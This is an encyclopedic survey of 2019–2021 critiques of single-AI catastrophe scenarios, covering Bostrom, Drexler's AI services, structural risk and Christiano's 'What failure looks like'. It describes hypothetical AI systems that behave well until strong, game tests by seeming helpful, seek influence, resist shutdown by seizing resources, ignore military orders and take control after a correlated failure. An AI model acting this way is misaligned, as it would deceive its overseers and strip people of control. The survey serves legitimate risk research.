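# Critiques of unipolar assumptions in AI risk research, 2019 to 2021

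## The single-AI picture of catastrophe and what it assumed

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence ask how advanced AI could kill most people or permanently end human control of the future. Until about 2019, most writers in the field pictured a single AI system that becomes far more capable than its makers, escapes their control, and uses its lead over everyone else to pursue a goal that nobody meant it to have. Between 2019 and 2021 several researchers, chiefly Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, argued that this picture left out failures arising from many AI systems, many owners and the competition between them. In this debate, a world is *unipolar* if a single AI-enabled power dominates and *multipolar* if several coexist.

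The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued for the older picture in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) developed the case at book length in *Superintelligence*. Both considered worlds with many AIs but had reasons for putting the single system first.

### How one system gets ahead

The root idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design, that the improved version would find more to improve, and that the process would soon carry it far past human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom put the idea as a rough equation:

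rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first the effort comes from human programmers. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. From then on, optimization power, the equation's numerator, grows with the system's capability. Unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, progress accelerates. As Bostrom admits, the equation is only qualitative, because neither quantity has a unit.

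In AI risk research, *takeoff* means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond that level. Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes, hours or days) from moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries). Later writers mostly use only two categories, fast (days or months) and slow (years). Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable, though he conceded that no change in history had been as fast as the one he expected; even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

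The speed of takeoff determines how much a head start is worth. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile, and estimated that the gap between the two superpowers ranged from one month to sixty. A rival four months behind would not have begun a week-long takeoff by the time the leader finished, but the same gap would hardly matter if takeoff lasted thirty years. In his intermediate example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project leads by six months. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, although their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*.

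Takeoff speed and polarity are separate questions. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a gradual takeoff could still leave one project decisively ahead. He was responding to a common view, often credited to Christiano, that gradual progress spreads across many projects through trade and theft, and that coalitions form to balance whoever is in front.

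A power with a decisive advantage could form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a dominant machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Any of these could solve global coordination problems.

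The leader might not use its advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom examined the reasons for human restraint and found that several need not apply to a machine. A state will not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI could have preferences that make the bet attractive. A unified AI also has no factions, whereas sixty people out of a hundred who seize power together have to worry that thirty-five of them will then turn on the other twenty-five.

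To argue that the outcome would be bad, Bostrom needed two further claims, both about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, and he also thought it technically easier to build a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and removing threats. Humans could threaten such an agent, and they are made of atoms it could use. Testing the system beforehand offers limited reassurance, because a weak AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*.

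Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for all Earth-originating life depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. In his explicitly imagined example, a very fast AI uses its ability to predict protein folding to design proteins, gets human laboratories to make them, and has working molecular nanotechnology about a week later. Some strategies for reducing risk need everyone to cooperate and some need a majority, but if the first mover determines the outcome, one well-placed group could in principle be enough. The safe design, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, needs to work only once and in one place, but it must do so on the first try and before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

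He considered sharp jumps in intelligence the most likely case, but not certain. He argued for planning around them because a strategy designed for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if a jump comes, while work done to prepare for a jump is still useful if none comes, since researchers can switch to making most AIs Friendly. This is a good argument, and it explains much of the field's early focus, but it assumes that a world in which most AIs are Friendly is safe, which Critch later disputed.

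### Why several powers would turn into one

Bostrom devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, and much of it concerns how they might still end in a singleton. One route is a second technological jump. Two projects might come out of takeoff a few days apart, with neither dominant. Because research would then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, the next major breakthrough might take only hours, and a lead of a few days would be enough for one project to dominate. Bostrom added that this effect disappears if ideas also leak between rivals correspondingly faster.

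Another route is through size. Large organizations waste effort on supervision and office politics because their members have interests of their own. A group of digital workers who all share one goal would avoid much of that waste, so firms and states that used them could keep growing. Bostrom credits Carl Shulman with the idea that selection would favour such "superorganisms", whose members would delete themselves for the good of the group. A state could also staff its army and police with copies of one loyal mind, replacing each copy after a short spell of work so that its loyalties don't drift.

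The powers might also unite by treaty. To enforce an agreement on matters of survival, an outside agency would have to be stronger than any signatory, which would effectively make it a singleton. Bostrom saw serious obstacles to such a treaty, since monitoring is expensive, cheats can hide, and the parties may fail to agree on terms. A *bargaining failure* occurs when parties fail to agree on an available outcome that they would all prefer to the one they get. In Bostrom's example, two people can make a deal worth a dollar, but each insists on sixty cents and neither gets anything. AI negotiators might handle this better than people do, or much worse. If one machine verifiably commits to refusing any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains, its partner must choose between 1 per cent and nothing. If both machines make this commitment, they cannot reach a deal and may go to war.

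These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive, and the one about treaties also supports the opposite view, because the same difficulties that make a world of rivals dangerous make it hard for the rivals to merge. In 2005 Bostrom judged it "more likely true than not" that a singleton would eventually form, partly by extending the historical trend from bands to city-states to nations.

Bostrom also thought a singleton might prevent problems such as arms races and dystopian evolution, though he warned that it would leave all of civilization exposed if it went wrong. By 2014 he was willing to say that a riskier takeoff might be worth accepting if a singleton was important enough for avoiding coordination disasters afterwards. The unipolar writers thus knew that competition could be deadly, and some of them hoped a single good power would end it.

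### Races and selection

*Superintelligence* already contains two mechanisms that the later critics relied on. The first is the *race to the bottom*, a competition in which each party gives up something they all value because any party that keeps it falls behind. In Bostrom's model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. A team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, the best performer wins, and the danger of the winning AI depends only on how extensive its team's precautions were. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team therefore does better by taking slightly fewer than the others, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

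The result is weaker when the teams have a stake in one another's success. It is also weaker when capabilities differ, because a clear leader has room for some caution. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and, less obviously, with more information. Teams that know they are behind take more risks, and in the model this outweighs, on average, the extra caution of teams that know they are ahead. The model is very simple and leaves out regulators, customers and accidents along the way, any of which could reward caution before the race is over.

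*Selection* can operate without a race or an endpoint. Variants that spread come to dominate, whether or not anyone chose them. Bostrom imagines an economy of emulations, meaning software copies of human minds, which can buy specialist modules for arithmetic, for conversation, and eventually for running their own lives. Emulations that keep doing their own thinking would be less efficient, and they would lose out if resources flow to the more efficient. Each purchase would be sensible, but together they could lead to a society of enormous technical power in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children".

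### Three assumptions in one word

"Unipolar" thus describes more than the number of powers left standing. In arguments about AI risk the word tends to run together three assumptions:

- One AI system, or whoever owns it, ends up dominant.
- The right unit of technical work is one human party and one AI system.
- A catastrophe is traceable to the goals of some agent, usually a machine with the wrong aim.

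A writer can reject any one of these assumptions and keep the others. Much of the confusion in the debate arose because some readers thought an author who rejected one had rejected them all.

Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that dominance does not follow from capability alone. All the copies of an AI program together might outperform the rest of humanity and still not be one strategic unit, because different owners control different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome for a new technology. Someone who agrees with her can still believe that the main technical job is to make each copy serve its owner faithfully. Christiano's position in 2019 was close to this.

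That job is called *intent alignment*. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person or institution it serves wants. When there is one human party and one system, this is also called single-single alignment. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes out of ignorance or help its owner harm other people, and the definition does not settle what happens when thousands of such systems work for thousands of rivals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both discussed building an AI to act on what humanity as a whole, rather than a single customer, would want if it knew more and thought better. But they were still asking how to give one system the right goal. Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, ARCHES, later treated the number of humans and the number of AIs as two separate variables.

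The assumption about goals is the easiest to overlook, because Bostrom drops it in parts of his book. In the emulation economy, no agent aims at the empty Disneyland and no machine has malfunctioned. The racing model keeps the assumption of dominance, since it ends with one winner and one dangerous AI, and that AI's bad goals may do the final damage. But the AI is dangerous because of the race's incentives, which put pressure on careful teams as well as reckless ones. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called this kind of danger structural risk.

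### Dissenters before 2019

The economist Robin Hanson was an early critic of the single-AI picture. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson doubted that any one insight would carry a project so far ahead. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more, and details tend to accumulate across an industry.

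Hanson expected an economy of cheap digital minds, and Bostrom drew on his work for the multipolar chapter. When workers can be copied, wages fall, possibly below what a human needs to live. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, humans own capital and can vote, so they might grow very rich as a species while earning nothing from work. But Bostrom doubted that slow biological owners could protect their capital from faster machines if property rights were weak.

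Christiano's dissent goes back to a guest note in Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a good idea gains more by selling it than by hoarding it, and does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was possible but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially one that took the world by surprise, would produce a decisive advantage, so they differed mainly about how likely the jump was.

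Others still assumed a single winner but saw the danger in competition. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the racing model in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. The blogger Scott Alexander went further in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay about competitions in which everyone sacrifices something they value and ends up worse off. One of his examples is a lake shared by many fish farms, whose owners stop filtering their waste because anyone who keeps paying for a filter is at a disadvantage. Alexander feared that such competition would eventually destroy all human values. But his remedy, a superintelligence that shared those values and was powerful enough to stop the competition everywhere, was as unipolar as anything Bostrom described.

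In "Ascended Economy?" (2016), Alexander described a different outcome, with no superintelligence in charge. Algorithms run companies, other algorithms own the shares, and the companies sell to one another. A mine supplies metal to a robot maker, which supplies robots to the mine, and output keeps growing even after no human customers remain. Critch told a similar story in 2021.

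## AI as services and risk from structure: Drexler, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 to 2020

In January 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report on a future in which advanced AI consists of many systems. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and much of the report responds to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a mind, with one agent pursuing one set of goals. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do for people and how developers make them.

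### General ability from bounded services

Drexler defines a *service* as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Most practical services are bounded, meaning they have a limited scope and use limited time and resources. His main example is translation. A translation program might do better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry than any human, but it would apply that knowledge only to the text it was translating. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns agents with goals about the future. A program whose only goal is to translate the current sentence gains nothing by acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. Drexler thought that stronger optimization would make such programs safer by removing any computation that doesn't help with the task, leaving the components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

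Drexler argued that a collection of narrow programs can have general intelligence, which he defined as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. He pointed out that developing a new service is itself a service, so a collection that includes it can extend itself to any task, even if no single member can do everything. He called the end point *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role in CAIS as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

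He also sketched how a system might match requests to services. Neural networks often represent images, sentences or products as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar items lie close together. A system could represent tasks and services in the same way and send each task to the nearest service. If no service were near enough, the task would go to one that adapts an existing program or trains a new one, and the user would still see a single, seamless system.

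Drexler expected developers to build many specialized systems because specialization is useful. Dividing work lets companies do things no individual could. A chemical firm gains little by teaching its chemists customer relations, since the two kinds of knowledge barely overlap. He found the same pattern in a neural network for translation that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component passed sentence fragments to a few "experts" from a pool of thousands of small networks. The experts all had the same architecture, but during training they came to specialize in different features of the text.

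Machines can also separate learning from performing. A thousand self-driving cars can send their experience to one development centre, which gathers it a thousand times as fast as a single car could. The centre trains and tests a better version of the software, then sends it to all the cars. Each car runs fixed software between updates, so its makers can test what they release. This would be much harder with an agent that kept rewriting itself.

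### Research without a self-improving agent

In Good's and Bostrom's accounts, the intelligence explosion comes from a machine working on its own design. Drexler agreed that AI could speed up AI research without any obvious limit. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. But these are separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, searching for better network architectures, building benchmarks and testing products, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to search for architectures, though people still had to define what the search covered. As tools take over more of the steps, each round of research produces better tools for the next, so the technology improves recursively without any single system improving itself.

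Drexler also argued that a machine able to turn itself into a superintelligence would first have to be good at building AI, and that its developers would have every reason to use that skill in their ordinary research. By the time anyone could build the self-improving agent Bostrom described, the world would probably already have superhuman AI services, including some for security and strategic advice. The agent might be enormously capable and still have no decisive advantage, because others would have highly capable AI too.

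Drexler rejected the assumption of a unified agent but left open whether one organization would end up dominant. He thought automated research was compatible with many competing groups and also with strong centralization, since a leader with fast-improving proprietary tools could pull far ahead.

Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe, either. The services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expected somebody to build them unless others actively prevented it. One of his examples is a learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares, then plant false news or crash a power grid to raise the value of the bet. Drexler also worried about criminals, about addictive products that people like even though they are harmful, and about services that interact in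 ways that make them behave collectively like an agent nobody designed.

Drexler also saw a weak form of instrumental convergence in the economy as a whole. Software that serves its users well stays in use, and competition drives improvements in technology, so the whole system tends towards self-preservation and growing capability without any program planning for them. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. He used the idea mainly to show that an economy can have such tendencies without being a wilful agent, whereas later multipolar critics worried about the tendencies themselves.

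### Would unified agents win anyway?

The main objection came the same month from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times. Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how several services would share that job. A network that learns a whole task at once can develop its own internal division of labour, which often works better than one that engineers design. But Drexler's proposal needed services with jobs that people understand. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain would count as a service,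 and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. Ngo also thought that many services would need the same mental faculties, which would make it more efficient to merge them. Some system would also have to choose and combine services for large new tasks. It would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

Competition would push in the same direction. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The remaining systems might merge into one, with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considered it more relevant than other threat models.

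Drexler's report already contained much of his answer. He asked what data and what measure of success could efficiently teach a single undifferentiated system both witty conversation and good driving. He also argued that separate parts can together contain more knowledge than one system that learns a single job. For example, children rarely chase balls on roads but often do on playgrounds, so a driving system could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained elsewhere. In his account, coordination is another service, and putting every function into one agent would hide the complexity of the work without reducing it.

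Large language models, which spread soon afterwards, are evidence against part of this answer, because a single model trained mostly on general text can translate, summarize, write code and hold a conversation. Companies still adapt such models to particular jobs and sell them as services, so Drexler predicted how people would use AI more accurately than how much one system could do.

Drexler answered the concern about AI chief executives by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expected machines to take over missile defence and high-speed trading, where delay is fatal or expensive. Strategy allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also list excellent options, so a leader could choose among them quickly and keep control. But if rivals gain even a small advantage by removing the human, companies still face the competitive pressure Ngo described.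 Neither writer estimated how large that advantage would be.

Finally, Ngo argued that unified agents would eventually overtake services even if services came first, because a worldwide agreement not to build such agents would be hard to keep. Drexler hoped that defenders would be ready by then, because superhuman systems would have rehearsed attacks and defences against one another and security services would have far more resources than any newcomer. But someone would have to build and govern a global security system of that strength, and Drexler acknowledged that his sketch raised more questions than he could explore in it.

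### Harm without malfunction or misuse

A month after Drexler proposed a different picture of AI systems, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe turned to the situation in which people build and use them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) started from the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person or one machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations between actors. They illustrated it with the railways of 1914. On one prominent and still contested reading, the trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped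 to start and widen the First World War.

Their main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. Suppose two countries each keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that the other can't find. Either could retaliate if attacked, so neither gains by striking first and both can wait out a crisis. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a *secure second strike*. Now one country uses AI to analyse its sensor data, perhaps only to defend itself, and gets much better at tracking the hidden launchers. Its rival can no longer be sure that its missiles would survive an attack, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire them before it loses them. The first country knows this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner.

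The risk of war has grown, even though the tracking software works as designed and nobody has obviously misused it. The war itself need not involve any AI, unlike the one in Critch's 2021 flash-war story, in which automated weapons escalate a conflict too quickly for people to stop it. A more cautious leader on one side might make little difference, since the missiles would be just as exposed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They left open whether the nuclear scenario is plausible, so the example shows that a structural risk is possible but not how large it is.

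Structure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

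The three categories overlap, as the Uber case shows. A crash that follows from a deliberate trade-off is an accident with structural causes, and some people would call it negligence. The distinction is more useful for choosing remedies than for classifying disasters. If pressure on every competitor causes the harm, one careful company may change little, so the remedy has to reach all of them through regulation, liability or shared norms. This is harder between countries, because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which rivals signed because they all stood to gain.

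Critch later cited the article as a successful example of thinking about AI risk without focusing on particular agents. But in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he added that it paid little attention to the feedback that keeps a harmful process going when someone tries to stop it.

Dafoe gave structural risk more attention in his September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, which described three perspectives on advanced AI. The superintelligence perspective is about an AI agent far more capable than humans. The ecological perspective is about a varied population of AI systems, some resembling agents and others services or corporations. For this perspective, Dafoe cited both Hanson's economy of digital minds and Drexler's services. The third perspective is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. On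 this view, AI could increase inequality, make repression easier or weaken nuclear stability even if no single system is very impressive. Dafoe regarded the three as compatible. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence still needs to understand the economic and political conditions in which it would emerge.

The essay also connected structure to the permanent loss of a good future. Dafoe observed that a race to the bottom can erode any value that reduces performance, not only safety, and called this *value erosion*. Unlike the race in Bostrom's model, this race has no set end, and it could continue long after every technical safety problem was solved. Later that year, Dafoe and several colleagues discussed possible remedies in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI".

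### Can slow progress still produce one winner?

This work makes a world of many actors easier to imagine, but it doesn't establish that such a world would last. Kokotajlo argued in August 2019 that it might not. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo used historical technology leads to estimate how far ahead an AI project would need to be. In the industrial period, a country about thirty years ahead of the rest of the world in technology might have been able to conquer it. The Germany of 1939, for example, would have been a terrifying opponent in 1910. If progress runs 10 times faster, thirty years' worth takes three years, and at 100 times faster it takes about four months. He thought a project could plausibly get that far ahead and stay there, partly by hoarding its innovations.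 The argument fails if takeoff also makes secrets leak ten times faster.

One reply was that a country's military strength depends on the world around it. The Germany of 1939 relied on trade that did not exist in 1910, and its war machine might have collapsed without that trade. Christiano's 2014 point about the drawbacks of hoarding also applies.

A more basic difficulty is that a lead measured in months may shrink when research speeds up. Suppose a rival is one year behind when takeoff begins, and everyone's research then becomes ten times faster. The rival can do the missing year's work in about five weeks. The leader is still ahead by one year's work at the old pace, not ten. To make that lead decisive, it has to accelerate more than its rivals do or keep them from learning what it has found.

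A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo concluded that one of its key arguments was seriously flawed, and he recommended leaving the post out of a review of the year's best work. The broader point does not depend on the historical calculations. Gradual progress makes a single winner less likely if knowledge spreads easily, but it has much less of this effect if one project can keep its best tools to itself.

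As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Several years of rapid progress have not produced a single leader, which counts against the expectation that one project would get far ahead of the others early.

It is weaker evidence about who will eventually dominate. A gap of a few months means little at today's pace, but it could matter a lot if automated research made progress a hundred times faster and the leader kept its methods secret. Comparisons of public models also miss whatever the companies have not released. A government could also take control of all the developers on its territory, which would turn several competitors into one power without any of them falling behind.

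## Christiano's "What failure looks like" and the replies to it, 2019 to 2020

On 17 March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, a short online essay about how AI could go badly wrong. He wrote that failure would probably not look like the stereotype, in which one malicious AI quickly gains a decisive advantage. In Part I, which he called "going out with a whimper", people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure and gradually lose control of where society is heading. In Part II, "going out with a bang", some AI systems come to seek influence, and human control ends abruptly.

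Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new. His story describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, but in a comment under the essay he said his median outcome was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also assumed that AI progress would take years, giving companies and governments time to put AI to work throughout the economy. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotypical AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory.

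### Goals that are easy to measure

Part I distinguishes tasks whose results can be measured quickly from tasks whose results can't. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search for actions that will change his vote. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano gave other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising someone's wealth on paper and giving them real control over resources.

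People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score well. People now influence the future by reasoning and talking about what they want. He thought this kind of reasoning would become weaker relative to the reasoning machines develop through trial and error.

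In Christiano's story, people try to use the new power by giving machines a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Profit can stand for the value a company gives its customers, and for a while the two rise together. Eventually, the most profitable strategies involve manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces with a target for public confidence create a false sense of security, hide their failures and intimidate people who complain. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so.

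At first people notice these problems and fix them with better proxies or new restrictions. But as the economy becomes more complex, designing the fixes also becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then hand that job to machines that learn by trial and error, and judge the results by another measure. Reform also becomes politically harder, because a state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, and because the machines are optimizing partly for the appearance of prosperity. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

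One reader objected that people and organizations have always optimized for what is easy to measure, and asked why AI would make this worse. Christiano answered that he was describing the machine learning of the time, which mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked. He agreed that advanced AI would not necessarily be better at measurable goals than at other goals.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Christiano's, shows how much damage a proxy does when nobody corrupts it. Give every option a measured score:

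score = true value + error

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). Because the two vary equally, on average half of any option's score is true value. The best-scoring of 100 options scores about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true value, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is true value. Searching harder widens the gap between score and value from about 1.8 to 2.7, but it also finds a better option.

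An imperfect measure is therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe, but the outcome changes if a few options can corrupt the measure. Suppose one option in a thousand contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its true value. Among 100 options there is usually no such trick, and the true value of the winner, the option with the highest score, averages about 1.6. Among 10,000 options about ten contain the trick, one of them almost always wins, and the winner's average true value falls to about 1.1. If the trick also does five points of real damage, the winner is about four points worse than an option picked at random. Heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve, can have a similar effect without any trick. The winner's score then comes mostly from error, and its true value can fall back towards the average as the number of options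 grows.

Most of Christiano's examples involve harmful tricks, such as suppressing complaints. History gives some reason to doubt that such tricks usually win. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, observed that people have relied on more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and optimized them ever harder, while life has kept getting better. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson record his objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). The objection is fair about the past, when people could usually see through the tricks and punish them, but Christiano predicts that people will lose this ability.

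### Selection for influence

Part II begins with patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears, it tends to spread until competition or deliberate suppression stops it. Christiano thought machine learning could produce similar patterns inside AI systems.

Training a system involves trying many *policies*, or ways of turning observations into actions, and refining those that perform well on some objective. Suppose training finds a policy that understands the world well and seeks influence. It will perform well in training, because good performance leads people to deploy and trust a system. A policy that aims only to do the task will score just as well, so selecting by score does not remove the influence-seeking policy.

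Christiano said he could not answer how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He saw reason to worry because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He found it more reassuring that training gradually modifies successful policies, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from influence-seeking. But if its understanding of the goal were still imperfect at that point, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

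Christiano explained in the comments that he worried less about a system reasoning that influence would help it reach a goal than about selection during training producing influence-seeking directly. His argument therefore does not depend on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Selection can have this effect without anyone giving the system a bad goal, as long as training produces varied policies and keeps the ones that score well.

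For the same reason, Christiano thought it made little difference whether the reasoning happened in a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Selection in a single network comes from gradient descent, which automatically adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. In an economy, it might come from engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep whatever works. Christiano accepted that building AI from separately trained parts, as Drexler proposed, might help people understand the AI and prevent influence-seeking from appearing. But he thought that once influence-seeking had appeared, a messy world of many systems would only give it more ways to spread.

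Testing can make matters worse, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, seeming so becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compared efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system, which works only while it can recognize what it is fighting. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to detect the influence-seekers, and selection may produce influence-seekers among the detectors too.

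In the story, influence-seeking systems are useful in the early years, making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People generally understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

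In Christiano's scenario, society eventually becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many systems fail at once. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath of a disaster than from continuing to cooperate. The trigger might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations unlike anything in their training, and those fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people trying to rebuild would face powerful systems that they could no longer remove. Control might also be lost quietly. Military leaders might issue an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and discover that their means of responding have the same problem.

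### Early objections from readers

The essay is vaguest about the correlated failure. One reader who later returned to it for examples found that it did not say whether the AIs would need to control armies or power grids, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Another reader doubted that the AIs would want a collapse, arguing that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose and so have reason to police one another. By comparison, every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but nobody expects this to happen.

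Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a frequent critic of proposals in the field, answered that such failures need little coordination. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time. He thought today's leaders refrain mainly because a coup would gain them nothing they want more than what they already have. Influence-seeking systems might decide differently, especially if they expected people to take back control later or saw a chance to seize human property during the chaos. The sceptical reader replied that it depends on how powerful each system is. A group of systems would find it difficult to cause a catastrophe against the opposition of the rest if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

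Carl Shulman thought the essay was misleading about how its scenario ends. The journalist Dylan Matthews had summarized it for Vox as a future in which machines make people irrelevant and are dangerously good at persuading them. Shulman argued that AI systems in conflict with humanity would end up controlling military force, so the scenario did include robot armies. Christiano agreed that this was an important part of Part II, and said that by "influence" he had always meant control of the military too. But he expected people to lose before robots could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war. He had concentrated on this earlier period, which might come about a year before the robot takeover, because it was the last time anyone could have changed the outcome.

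Shulman also doubted that the scenario in Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, and that if they had lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly everything else. The only in-between outcome he could imagine was a patchwork in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

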